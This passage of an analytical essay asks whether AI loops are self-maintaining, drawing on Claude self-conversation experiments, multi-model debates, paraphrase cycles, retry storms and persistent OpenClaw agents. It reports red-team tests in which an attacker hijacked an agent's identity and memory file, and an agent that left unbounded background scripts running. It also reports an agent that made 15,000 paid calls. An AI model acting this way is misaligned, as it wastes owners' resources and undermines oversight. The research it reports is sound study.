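Rubin and colleagues make a broader argument that would exclude every program. They claim that no algorithm can fully capture closure, and they appeal to the halting problem, the proven fact that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. To confirm closure within a finite time, they argue, one would have to check that every loop of dependence completes, and no algorithm can do this for an arbitrary system. But we can still settle particular cases, and programmers often prove that a given program stops. The paper also describes closure as a process that never halts, but many ordinary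 programs, such as web servers, run indefinitely by design. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions on computability provisional.

The laws of chemistry need no upkeep, but a computer does, because disks fail, fans clog with dust, and people have to replace them. A defender of software closure might argue that a program should not have to maintain its computer, since no organism maintains the laws of nature it relies on. Hintze says something close to this in comparing the box to the physics and chemistry around a cell. The comparison works for the rules that the box applies, but not for the machine that applies them.

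## Conversation loops between language models

In a conversation loop, the harness passes each model's reply to the other model, along with the whole exchange so far. Each reply therefore influences the replies after it.

The transcript soon becomes much longer than the instruction that started the conversation. If the instruction is 20 words long and each reply is 200, a model writing the thirty-first reply reads 20 words from a person and 6,000 from the two models. If those 6,000 words are warm and solemn, the next reply is more likely to be warm and solemn too, because language models tend to continue a text in the same style.

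### The transcript as a constraint

The transcript meets Montévil and Mossio's two conditions for being a constraint on the writing of the next reply. The reply would be different without the transcript, and writing the reply doesn't change the earlier text. The relevant time scale is a single reply, because the transcript grows over a whole conversation. The loop also produced nearly all of the transcript, so it produces at least one of the constraints on its own activity.

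Whether the loop has to maintain this constraint depends on how long it runs. While the conversation fits in the context window, every remark stays there word for word. An early remark may matter less as the conversation grows, but the models don't have to repeat it to keep it there.

That changes when the window is full. Suppose the window holds 100 messages and the harness drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. By message 1,000, new messages have replaced the entire text nine times. Any habit of style that has lasted since the beginning is there only because the models kept reproducing it. The conversation is quite like a flame, which keeps its shape while the gas in it is constantly replaced.

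The main experiments on these loops ran for 10 to 50 turns, which should fit easily in the context window. They can show that patterns form, but they are poor evidence that a pattern renews itself as old text drops out.

### What copies of Claude do when they talk to each other

The best-known case comes from the system card, or testing report, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages.

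Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. The word "consciousness" appeared in each of 200 conversations of 30 turns, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji.

Claude reached the same state even when automated safety tests gave it particular tasks or roles, doing so within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions. In one interaction, an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude went from writing about darknet nodes and cryptocurrency to writing lines about a gateless gate.

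In another version of the open-ended experiment, the models could end the conversation whenever they chose. They brought it to a natural close after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase began. By then, they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other.

This early exit helps to separate a conversation's pattern from its continuation. In the 30-turn version, the harness requested another reply whatever the last one contained, so even a blank message kept the exchange going. A flame's heat, by contrast, affects whether the burning continues. When Anthropic let the models' output affect the length of the conversation, the models ended it. Having the option to leave may have prompted the models to use it, but the result doesn't support the idea that these conversations sustain themselves.

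Anthropic ran a similar experiment on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Each model had 200 conversations with itself, again 30 turns long. The conversations began with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and their endings differed between models.

| Model | How the conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
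| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss, with infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. These results cover Claude models only up to April 2026. Newer models have followed, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September.

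Every model had the same set-up, so the differences must come mainly from the models' weights. The harness also affected how the conversations ended. In one conversation between copies of Mythos Preview, one copy wrote that if another symbol came, it would "let it be the last word rather than answering". The copies still went on exchanging emoji and goodbyes, because the harness kept prompting them to reply.

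### Debates between different models

Two copies of one model have the same habits, so their conversations can't show which copy is influencing the other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) therefore compares debates between copies of a model with debates between different models. The debates covered 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One agent's instructions contained reasons to support a proposal, and the other's contained reasons to oppose it. Each debate began with a neutral opening statement and ran for 20 turns.

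Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers, using a standard technique that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then subtracted the average for each topic so that the remainder would mostly reflect the speaker and the style. When models debated themselves, their replies began in roughly the same region, but each model's replies drifted towards a separate region over the turns.

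To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each model:

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) measures the spread of model A's final replies as their average squared distance from their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of B, the model whose replies lie closest. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as a sign that A's region is separate from B's.

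However, the formula makes a score below 1 impossible. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of each set plus the squared distance between their centres, d². So

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + d²) / W(A)

Two sets of replies that overlapped completely would score 2, so the scores mean little without the spreads, which Ko and Geiping also give. From these we can calculate that the distance between the centre of Nemotron's region and the centre of the nearest other model's region is only a little over half of Nemotron's typical spread. For Gemini Flash, which has the highest score, the distance is about equal to its typical spread.

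Ko and Geiping also report a more informative measure, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well labels sort points into groups. In a two-dimensional projection of the final replies, the score was 0.066 when replies were labeled by model and −0.032 when they were labeled by topic. The grouping by model is weak, but a test with randomly shuffled labels indicates that it is not due to chance.

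Eight models have separation scores, although the paper's abstract mentions seven. The eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in 10-turn conversations with itself because of the cost, so the comparison between different models covers the other seven.

To check whether the debating roles had created these regions, Ko and Geiping made both agents neutral "discussants", and the models still separated. They also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, which vary the element of chance in the replies, and the conversations ended in similar places.

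The regions are broad, however, so Ko and Geiping's term "attractor-like" is more accurate than "attractor". If a model were strongly attracted to one way of talking, its replies on different topics should become more alike. That happened for three of the eight models, but for the other five, the replies ended further apart than they began.

Two different models usually ended closer together after debating each other than after each debated itself, by about 24 per cent on average. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved on a scale where 0 means that it stayed at its usual endpoint and 1 means that it went all the way to its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell whether it is easily influenced in general. All five of Haiku's partners moved further towards Haiku than Haiku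 moved towards them, although with Qwen 3.5 the difference was within the margin of error.

One speaker's messages constrain what the other writes, and the effect can be much stronger in one direction. In a debate about mobile phones, Haiku kept asking whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Its partner, Gemini Flash Lite, praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to comment on the conversation in the same way.

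### Loops that keep only the latest text

In a simpler kind of loop, the model receives only the latest text, not a growing transcript. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two such loops for 50 steps each, using the same small model and the same starting sentence about music's power to connect people. The prompt in one loop was to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning, and in the other it was to summarise the text and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

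The rewriting loop settled down. Tacheny measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical, and each version scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the one before. The negating loop kept wandering, with successive versions mostly scoring between 0.2 and 0.6 against each other and mostly below 0.2 against the original sentence. The prompt therefore determined whether the loop settled, at least for this model and this sentence. An attractor of this kind can depend on an instruction that the loop neither produces nor maintains.

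In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied repeated paraphrasing on a larger scale. They had eight models paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences 15 times, using each paraphrase as the input for the next. The wording usually settled into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier, even though there are many ways to say the same thing. For example, versions of a sentence about the American Senate alternated between "In this way" and "In this manner".

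They measured the cycle by counting how much of the text had changed since two steps before:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after i rounds, and d is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. A perfect two-step cycle would give τ = 1. The English results ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. Tacheny's rewriting loop showed no such alternation, probably because Tacheny compared meanings, whereas Wang and colleagues compared wording. Two sentences that differ only in wording are almost identical by Tacheny's measure.

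The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when Wang and colleagues varied the prompt at random, switched between four models, or made the output more random. When they altered 5 per cent of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

They then showed the model the previous paraphrase as well and required the new one to differ from both, which produced a three-step cycle. A simple explanation is that a model seems to favour a few wordings of any sentence, and a paraphrase is not supposed to repeat its input. The model therefore alternates between two favoured wordings when it has to avoid one, and rotates through three when it has to avoid two. The instructions and the favoured wordings then explain the length of the cycle, without any need for the text to maintain itself.

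### Why conversations settle

In *Claude Finds God*, a journalist interviewing the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish called the spiritual bliss pattern "some sort of feedback loop". The blogger Scott Alexander suggests, in Ko and Geiping's summary, that each copy of the model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and that these small increases compound. If each reply were 5 per cent warmer than the last, the conversation would be more than four times as warm after 30 replies. A person talking to the model would normally interrupt this by changing the subject.

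Compounding is a plausible explanation for warmth in Claude Opus 4, but not every tendency grows. In Ko and Geiping's experiments, flattery increased over time for GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, and decreased for Claude Haiku, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. When models had neutral roles, their opinions on the topics settled at a steady level rather than becoming more extreme. The compounding explanation therefore also needs an account of which tendencies a model amplifies.

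Ko and Geiping also describe the view that a model without a human partner falls back on the character that its training reinforced most. This fits the changes between generations of Claude, since Anthropic trained each one differently. The two explanations are compatible, because training could set the direction of a small bias and the loop could then amplify it.

Simple repetition probably contributes too. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles they observed to language models' tendency to reinforce patterns in text, though they say the reasons need more study. In Ko and Geiping's conversations, vocabulary narrowed over time, and consecutive replies generally shared more wording. The overlap became large for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models and stayed small for Grok and Claude.

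The models may also have little else to talk about. In some conversations in Anthropic's 2026 experiment, they began by inventing a small task to pursue together but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic noted that the conversations generally lacked direction when nobody outside had set an objective. This can't be the full explanation, since Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached spiritual bliss even when it had a task.

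### Does an attractor show self-maintenance?

Repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians brings the display to about 0.739, whatever the starting number. This number is an attractor that results from applying the same function repeatedly, and it does not maintain itself. The paraphrasing loops seem to be much the same. The model and the instruction stay fixed, each text is the input for the next, and the sequence ends up among wordings that the model tends to produce.

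A conversation between language models could also be described as a fixed rule applied repeatedly, with some chance added, because the weights don't change and the harness always does the same thing with the transcript. But if that ruled out self-maintenance, it would rule it out for flames too, since they also follow fixed laws. For the same reason, it is hard to settle the wider dispute over whether attractors affect their own dynamics by pointing to a rule. It is more useful to ask whether the pattern, once present, supplies something it needs to continue.

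An experimenter could test this by letting two copies of Claude Opus 4 reach spiritual bliss, replacing the blissful messages with ordinary ones and letting the conversation continue. If the pattern came back at once, the weights and the instruction would be mainly responsible for it, but if it stayed away, the transcript must have been sustaining it. Neither Anthropic nor Ko and Geiping report such an experiment.

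Claude Opus 4 produced Sanskrit and silence only after the transcript had built up. Its weights and instruction were the same throughout, so the transcript does help to produce the pattern. But most new conversations reached the pattern from scratch. In this respect, the pattern is more like a convection cell, which soon forms again if someone stops the liquid moving, than a flame, which has to be relit.

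A conversation that still fits in the context window is therefore best classed as a mere cycle. Each turn adds to the text that constrains the next, but the whole transcript would remain if the conversation stopped. A conversation that has outgrown its window can be flame-like, because its style survives only if the models keep producing it. Even then, only the style maintains itself. The harness keeps the conversation going and would do so just as well if the style disappeared.

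### One constraint or several?

None of these conversations shows closure, which would require at least two constraints that do different jobs and maintain each other. The most obvious candidates are the two speakers' messages. If we call the speakers A and B, A's messages steer B's replies, and B's messages steer A's:

A's messages → B's messages → A's messages

A's messages and B's messages seem to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition, since each set directly helps to produce more of the other, but when A and B are copies of one model with the same instruction, it makes more sense to count the shared text as one constraint. The two sets do the same job, and exchanging the names would change nothing. Each reply also responds to the whole transcript, including the speaker's own earlier messages. A convection cell is likewise one pattern, although the liquid rises on one side and sinks on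 the other.

A summary of older text is another candidate. It can steer many replies, and those replies go into the next summary. The summary and the replies work at different speeds, like the hurricane's moist air and surface wind. However, the replies mainly give the model material to condense, which is more like putting flour in an oven than repairing the oven.

The case for closure would be stronger if the two models had different roles, with one always asking questions and the other always answering them. Each answer would prompt another question, which would steer the next answer. If no instruction had assigned the roles and the conversation had outgrown its context window, each model's habit might last only because of the other's. The case for closure would then be about as strong as it is for the autocatalytic set of three molecules.

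The evidence so far suggests that conversations do not readily support such a division of labour. In Ko and Geiping's debates, system prompts assigned the agents opposing sides from outside the conversation, but the opposition usually weakened anyway. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last ones, while the share of each message devoted to rebuttal fell from about 16 to 6 per cent. Grok 4.1 was an exception and stayed strongly supportive throughout. Most of the other models became more alike as they talked, whereas a closed system would need their differences to last.

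## Retry cycles and runaway tool use

A retry cycle, unlike a conversation loop, continues only because an attempt has failed. Retrying usually makes sense because many software faults are brief and a second try succeeds.

People use "retry loop" for two different failures. An agent may keep trying because its code has no effective limit, or retries may keep a whole service overloaded even after the original fault has gone. Only the overload is like a flame, which keeps burning after the match that lit it has gone out.

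### Agents that have no effective limit

Every agent loops, but the loop is a fault when it has no effective condition for ending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault an "infinite agentic loop", in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool use, other agents or workflow steps.

Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. One of its functions works like this:

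1. The code sends the message history to the model.
2. The model replies, and a status label shows whether it has asked for a tool.
3. If it has asked for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history.
4. The code sends the longer history to the model, and the cycle repeats.

The loop ends only when the model stops calling tools, because the code sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit. If the model calls a tool the code doesn't handle, the code adds nothing to the history and sends the same text again.

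Calling loops like this one "infinite" is a slight exaggeration. If each call had a 90 per cent chance of leading to another search, the loop would average 10 calls, and at 99 per cent it would average 100. The total number of words sent rises faster than the number of calls, because each call sends the whole history again. If every round adds 500 words, 10 calls send 27,500 words and 100 calls send about 2.5 million.

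Hou and colleagues wrote a program to look for such paths in 6,549 Python projects that use language-model agents. It found 340 candidates, which a language model then cut to 74. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit in a place where the program failed to recognise it.

Retries without a limit were the largest group, with 17 of the 68. In the LiteRAG project, the code prompts the model for a plan, and prompts it again whenever the code cannot parse the plan or rejects it. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again.

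"Confirmed" means that reviewers found a path in the code that could repeat without limit. The study did not observe agents running, so it does not show how often any of these loops has run away. The 47 projects are less than 1 per cent of the total, but the program missed at least seven loops that other methods found.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case involving a running agent from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted value, and the tool it used to reformat the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. It ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved.

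That is more than four calls a second, so the agent was probably making many calls at once. Churchill argues that the software should have checked a spending limit before each call, because an alert afterward would have come too late.

The agent's retrying looks like a mere cycle, a loop whose activity maintains none of the conditions it runs on. The failed attempts did not keep the value corrupted or the formatting tool broken. The agent would probably have got stuck again if somebody had wiped its history and restarted it on the same record, whereas repairing the record would have left it with nothing to retry.

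Some agent loops could outlast their original cause. Suppose a search tool breaks for a minute and an agent fails 30 times. The tool then recovers, but the model still has 30 error messages in its input and keeps producing workarounds that fail. Earlier failures would now be leading to later ones. An experimenter could test this by repairing a tool mid-loop and comparing the stuck agent with a fresh one. Hou and colleagues' method would not find such cases, because they deliberately excluded loops whose lack of progress is not visible in the code.

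### When retries keep an overload going

In a metastable failure, a temporary disturbance overloads a service, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the disturbance ends. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave this pattern its name. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but complained that it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the pattern well.

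Metastable failures are common in large computer systems. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, reviewed hundreds of incident reports and described 22 such failures at 11 organisations. One at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries helped sustain over half of the failures, and engineers often call these cases retry storms.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a request gets no answer in time, the program that sent it tries again, up to three attempts in total. When a fault halves the service's capacity for a few minutes, requests arrive faster than the service can handle them, a queue builds up, and requests start to time out.

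Engineers then fix the fault, and capacity returns to 1,000. If every request is still timing out, though, the 700 new requests each second produce

700 × 3 = 2,100 attempts a second

This is more than twice what the service can handle, so the queue stays long and the next requests time out too. Demand and capacity are both back to normal, but almost nobody gets an answer. The service is fully busy, but it reaches each attempt after the sender has stopped waiting.

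To be sure of recovering, the service needs demand low enough that even three attempts per request fit within its capacity:

3 × demand < 1,000, so demand < 333

Huang and colleagues generalize this formula. The safe load is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, then divided by the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. In the example, only the load changes, by a factor of three. Without a limit on retries, no load would be safe.

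A service running at 700 is therefore in what Bronson and colleagues call a vulnerable state. It works normally until something disturbs it. Operators accept this risk because keeping two-thirds of their machines idle would be expensive.

The service can handle 300 more requests a second than it normally receives, so a smaller surge in demand will not overload it. A larger surge does lasting harm only if it continues long enough for retries to build up. When the surge ends, the load will be the normal 700 requests a second multiplied by the retry factor, which exceeds the service's capacity of 1,000 only if the factor is above about 1.43. If engineers fix the fault before the factor reaches that level, the queue will drain without further help.

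### Why wasted work matters

The example depends on its assumption that every request times out during the overload, because extra traffic alone would not keep the retry storm going.

Suppose the service immediately rejected whatever it could not handle and answered the other 1,000 attempts in time. At 2,100 attempts a second, about 52 per cent would fail. If failures fall at random, the average number of attempts per request would be

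1 + 0.52 + 0.52² ≈ 1.8

The load would drop to about 1,260 a second. Only about 21 per cent of attempts would then fail, so the load would drop again, to about 870, which is within capacity. The storm would die out even though the retry rule and the demand had not changed.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simulation in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026). The simulated server could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, while a second program resent every unanswered request every four steps. The system recovered from a mild surge in demand, but after a stronger one the backlog grew without limit because the server spent more and more of its time on repeats of requests it had already answered.

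Each program tends towards stability on its own. The server works through its queue, and the program that resends requests clears its list as answers arrive, but together they can keep each other from settling. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that limiting the number of retries does not remove this danger, which fits the example with three attempts. In their simulation, waiting longer before each successive retry does remove it, but they prefer to have the server handle new requests before repeats, which avoids the extra delay.

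### How each compares with a flame

| Feature | Candle flame | Agent loop with no limit | Retry storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A match | An error or an awkward input | A surge in demand or a loss of capacity |
| Threshold | Enough heat to vaporise wax and ignite the vapour | Usually none, since one failure can start it | An overload that lasts until retries can sustain it |
| Persists without the trigger? | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
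| What it uses up | Wax and oxygen | Credit and computing time | New requests and the server's capacity |
| What ends it | Loss of fuel, air or heat | A limit, an empty account, a repair or a lucky output | Less demand, more capacity, a restart or a different retry rule |

The retry storm closely resembles a flame. At the same load of 700 requests a second, well within its capacity of 1,000, the service can run normally for years or stay jammed for hours, just as a candle in a still room can be lit or unlit.

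The storm also has to keep renewing itself. Each request disappears after three attempts, so the requests that started the storm are gone within seconds. It continues only because the congestion makes new requests fail. If the retries stopped, the queue would shrink by 300 requests every second, and a backlog of 9,000 would clear in half a minute. The storm therefore counts as flame-like, because the retries maintain the congestion they depend on, which would otherwise clear.

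Operators stop retry storms much as one would put out a fire. In more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, operators cut the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Some restarted servers to clear the queues. A restart changes neither the code nor the demand, so if it works, the backlog must have been sustaining the failure. Restarting the accounting agent would have cleared its history, but the corrupted value would have remained.

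A retry storm resembles a flame less closely in how it gets fuel. A candle flame melts its own wax and draws in its own air. A retry storm generates more traffic from each request that arrives anyway, but it doesn't attract more customers. This makes it more like a hurricane, whose wind extracts heat faster from a sea that was already warm.

Even so, a retry storm is a better match than a long conversation loop, in which only the style maintains itself. The failures in a retry storm produce the traffic that causes more failures.

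Agents can also take part in retry storms. Five of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed could exhaust an outside service's call limit. If thousands of agents kept retrying the same overloaded service, each agent's loop might be a mere cycle while the congestion they caused together maintained itself like a flame.

### Does it matter that engineers wrote the retry rule?

An obvious objection is that a retry storm is only the result of a rule someone wrote for resending failed requests. On this view, the storm maintains itself no more than an alarm clock does when it rings every ten minutes.

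But the rule alone cannot explain why a storm is happening now, because the same code, capacity and demand are also compatible with normal service. The explanation must also include the backlog, which earlier retries helped to build. The alarm clock has no such backlog, and its next ring does not depend on whether the last one failed.

The retries maintain the congestion even though people wrote the retry rule, just as a candle flame vaporises its own wax with a wick that people made.

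Some metastable failures don't need a retry rule. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, answers 90 per cent of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The overloaded database responds too late to refill the cache, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues.

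The lack of intent behind a retry storm does not support the comparison, because the accounting agent's loop was also unintended and was still a mere cycle.

The objection identifies one real difference, since an engineer can rewrite the retry rule during a retry storm but nobody can rewrite the chemistry of burning wax. It would also be a strong objection to any claim of closure based on the retry rule, because the storm neither makes nor repairs that rule. But a process can be flame-like without meeting the much stricter requirements for closure.

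### Two parts or one?

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' account could still suggest closure, because it involves two programs that affect each other. The retry storm does not produce the programs, but it maintains the server's queue and the other program's list of unanswered requests. The long queue delays answers, which keeps requests on the list. The list generates retries, which keep the queue long. The queue and the list do different jobs and depend on each other directly, so the requirement of direct dependence does not rule them out.

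A constraint has to act at a different pace from its production, and the queue does not. If 5,000 attempts are waiting and the server handles 1,000 a second, a new arrival waits five seconds while the server clears everything ahead of it. The queue is therefore completely renewed in the time it takes to delay one request. The list turns over at a similar pace, since each request leaves it after three attempts.

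This is also true of the hot region and the rising current in a candle flame. The congestion as a whole can last for hours while individual requests come and go in seconds, so it can count as a constraint on what happens to each request. The queue and the list are better described as two aspects of that constraint. As with the candle, this depends partly on how we describe the system, and a retry storm in which one part changed much more slowly than the other would be harder to classify.

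## Persistent swarms of agents

The parts of a persistent swarm change at very different rates. An agent may write a message in seconds, finish a session in an hour and follow the same file of notes for weeks. By contrast, the queue and the retry list in an overloaded service turn over at about the same pace, which is one reason to count them as a single constraint. The agents in a swarm can also have different jobs. If any of the three kinds of AI loop contains differentiated constraints that maintain one another, it is probably the persistent swarm.

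### What keeps a swarm running

The agents in OpenLife run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a timer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents that ran on the same program in February 2026.

OpenClaw can wake an agent in two ways. A "heartbeat" calls the model every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to work through a checklist. A scheduled job runs at a set time, such as seven every morning. OpenClaw inserts several text files into the model's input, including those that hold the agent's name, persona and operating instructions. The agent also keeps daily logs and a long-term memory file. It can edit all of these files, including its instructions. Before compressing a long session, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information.

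An agent with a command line can start background scripts, ordinary programs that keep running without further calls to the model. Groups of agents often share a forum, or a repository that stores files and records every change to them. Designers may also assign roles, such as a planner that divides up the work, a worker that carries out a piece, and a checker that tests the result.

Arrangements like these can outlast individual members. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running public experiment whose organisers gave agents a shared goal, memory files, computers, group chat and email. On day 323, one agent left and another arrived, immediately writing a guide to its first day. A third agent wrote most of a 46-section handbook. When the last section failed to upload, five agents noticed, and the agent that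 had added it uploaded it again the next day. This account comes from AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, which a language model writes, so it deserves some caution. The agents were repairing a shared handbook that may guide new members but doesn't produce them.

### Six agents in a laboratory

Shapira and colleagues gave each agent an email account, an unrestricted command line and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) with lasting storage. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They were looking for security flaws, so their findings about self-maintenance were mostly incidental.

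Three of the agents, called Ash, Doug and Mira, made 707 edits to text files in 22 days, or about 11 per agent per day, according to *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a page on the Agents of Chaos website. Only 71 of the edits, roughly one for every five sessions, changed a long-term memory file. Most of the rest were to daily logs, task lists, essays and similar files.

The memory file could carry an outsider's influence as easily as the agent's own. On 11 February, an attacker took over Ash's identity, and Ash rewrote its memory file under the name Amber. Ten minutes later it rewrote the file again, still as Amber. The agent went back to being Ash in a separate session, but the logs don't show it overwriting the memory file there, so they aren't evidence that it repaired the file.

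The researchers also tried to trap agents in loops. When one of them asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing changed, Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to record the time of its last check in a file and to watch for that file going out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping rule, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to shut down, but it left its two scripts running.

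Neither of the two scripts starts or repairs the other, though they have different jobs and could be drawn as a circle, since one changes a file that the other reads. Both also keep running without the agent, so they are not precarious.

### How long did the message relay run?

In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. According to an early version of the paper, this relay lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments). According to the version now on the project's website, it lasted about one hour, on 8 February, and then the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going.

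One hour is much more plausible than nine days. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens is fewer than 300 an hour, or about 200 words, which is very little for two agents that were supposed to answer every message. Over one hour it is 1,000 a minute, which is reasonable for a busy exchange. The shorter figure probably comes from someone checking the logs, since the Agents of Chaos *Suggestions* page collects proposed corrections, each with evidence from chat or session logs. Flux had set up another job to look for messages from Ash indefinitely, which may have made a finished conversation look unfinished, though this is a guess.

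The story that a person was prompting the agents all along concerns an earlier incident. Some agents had begun replying back and forth, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more. Shapira and colleagues designed the relay to deliberately produce the kind of back-and-forth between agents that they had first seemed to see by accident.

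The earlier incident shows how easily observers can mistake a loop that depends on outside input for a self-sustaining one. An exchange that needs a person's message every few turns is like Bickhard's vat of chemicals, in which pumps supply everything the reaction needs. Watching the exchange for longer would not reveal this dependence. Somebody has to withhold the outside messages and see whether the exchange continues, just as taking the match away shows whether a candle will burn without it.

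The relay apparently continued without new messages from people, but only for an hour. The agents then ended it themselves, much as copies of Claude ended their conversations when Anthropic gave them the option. Even that hour is weak evidence, because OpenClaw's scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February, and people had to notice the failures and restart the jobs.

### Do the files maintain one another?

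The six agents used computing time and paid model calls that their owners supplied. They also relied on people for direction. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents kept asking for detailed instructions, even after their owners told them to act autonomously, and rarely set timers unless an owner asked.

The model's weights, OpenClaw, the recurring timers and any text file the agent didn't edit all shaped a session without being changed by it. The agents had made their own notes and scripts and some of the timers, but not the weights or OpenClaw. They could revise their instructions, but the first version came from a set-up dialogue with a person.

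When an agent stops, its files remain on the disk, but they can go out of date. A task list that nobody updates soon describes work that is finished or no longer matters, and it then misleads later sessions. So an agent's activity does help keep its notes useful. But the heartbeat would wake an agent with useless notes just as reliably as one with good notes.

The agent's particular character and projects do depend on the notes. An OpenLife agent called sami rewrote its persona file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". If sami stopped updating such files, OpenClaw would still run an agent, but less and less would connect that agent with the earlier sami. The agent's character and projects are therefore flame-like in the same limited way as the style of a long conversation.

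The best candidates for closure are the instructions and the memory file. The instructions influence what the agent records in its memory, and the memory influences how the agent later revises its instructions:

instructions → memory → instructions

These files have different jobs, since the instructions cover how to act and the memory file covers what has happened. The dependence is direct if the model has both files in its input while it writes. On a generous reading, the ring therefore meets the definition of closure, as Hintze's ring of genome and weights does. It also has the same weakness, because both files would survive if the agent never ran again. The reading is generous because an agent can keep its instructions by leaving them alone, so the memory file may change them without helping to maintain them.

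Timers look more promising because some of them do run out. A recurring timer counts as a constraint because it survives each use, but the agent doesn't need to renew it. A one-time timer disappears when it goes off, so the agent has to set another, but being used up makes it more like fuel than a constraint.

An agent could get round this by setting a new timer in every session, which would keep up a schedule for weeks even though each timer lasted only hours. Over that longer period the schedule could count as a constraint, just as a steady supply of short-lived enzyme molecules does in the hardening of bone. If the agent also used its notes to work out when to set the next timer, the notes would help to maintain the schedule, and the schedule would start the sessions in which the agent updated the notes.

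That would be closer to closure than anything Shapira and colleagues observed. If the agent failed to set a timer, the schedule would lapse at once and the notes would gradually go out of date. In their study, OpenClaw's heartbeat would have woken the agents even if they had set no timer.

### Does a division of labour help?

A worker agent and a checker agent have different roles, but the worker mostly gives the checker output to check, as a mill gives a bakery flour. They would maintain each other only if each repaired something the other runs on, such as its tools or instructions.

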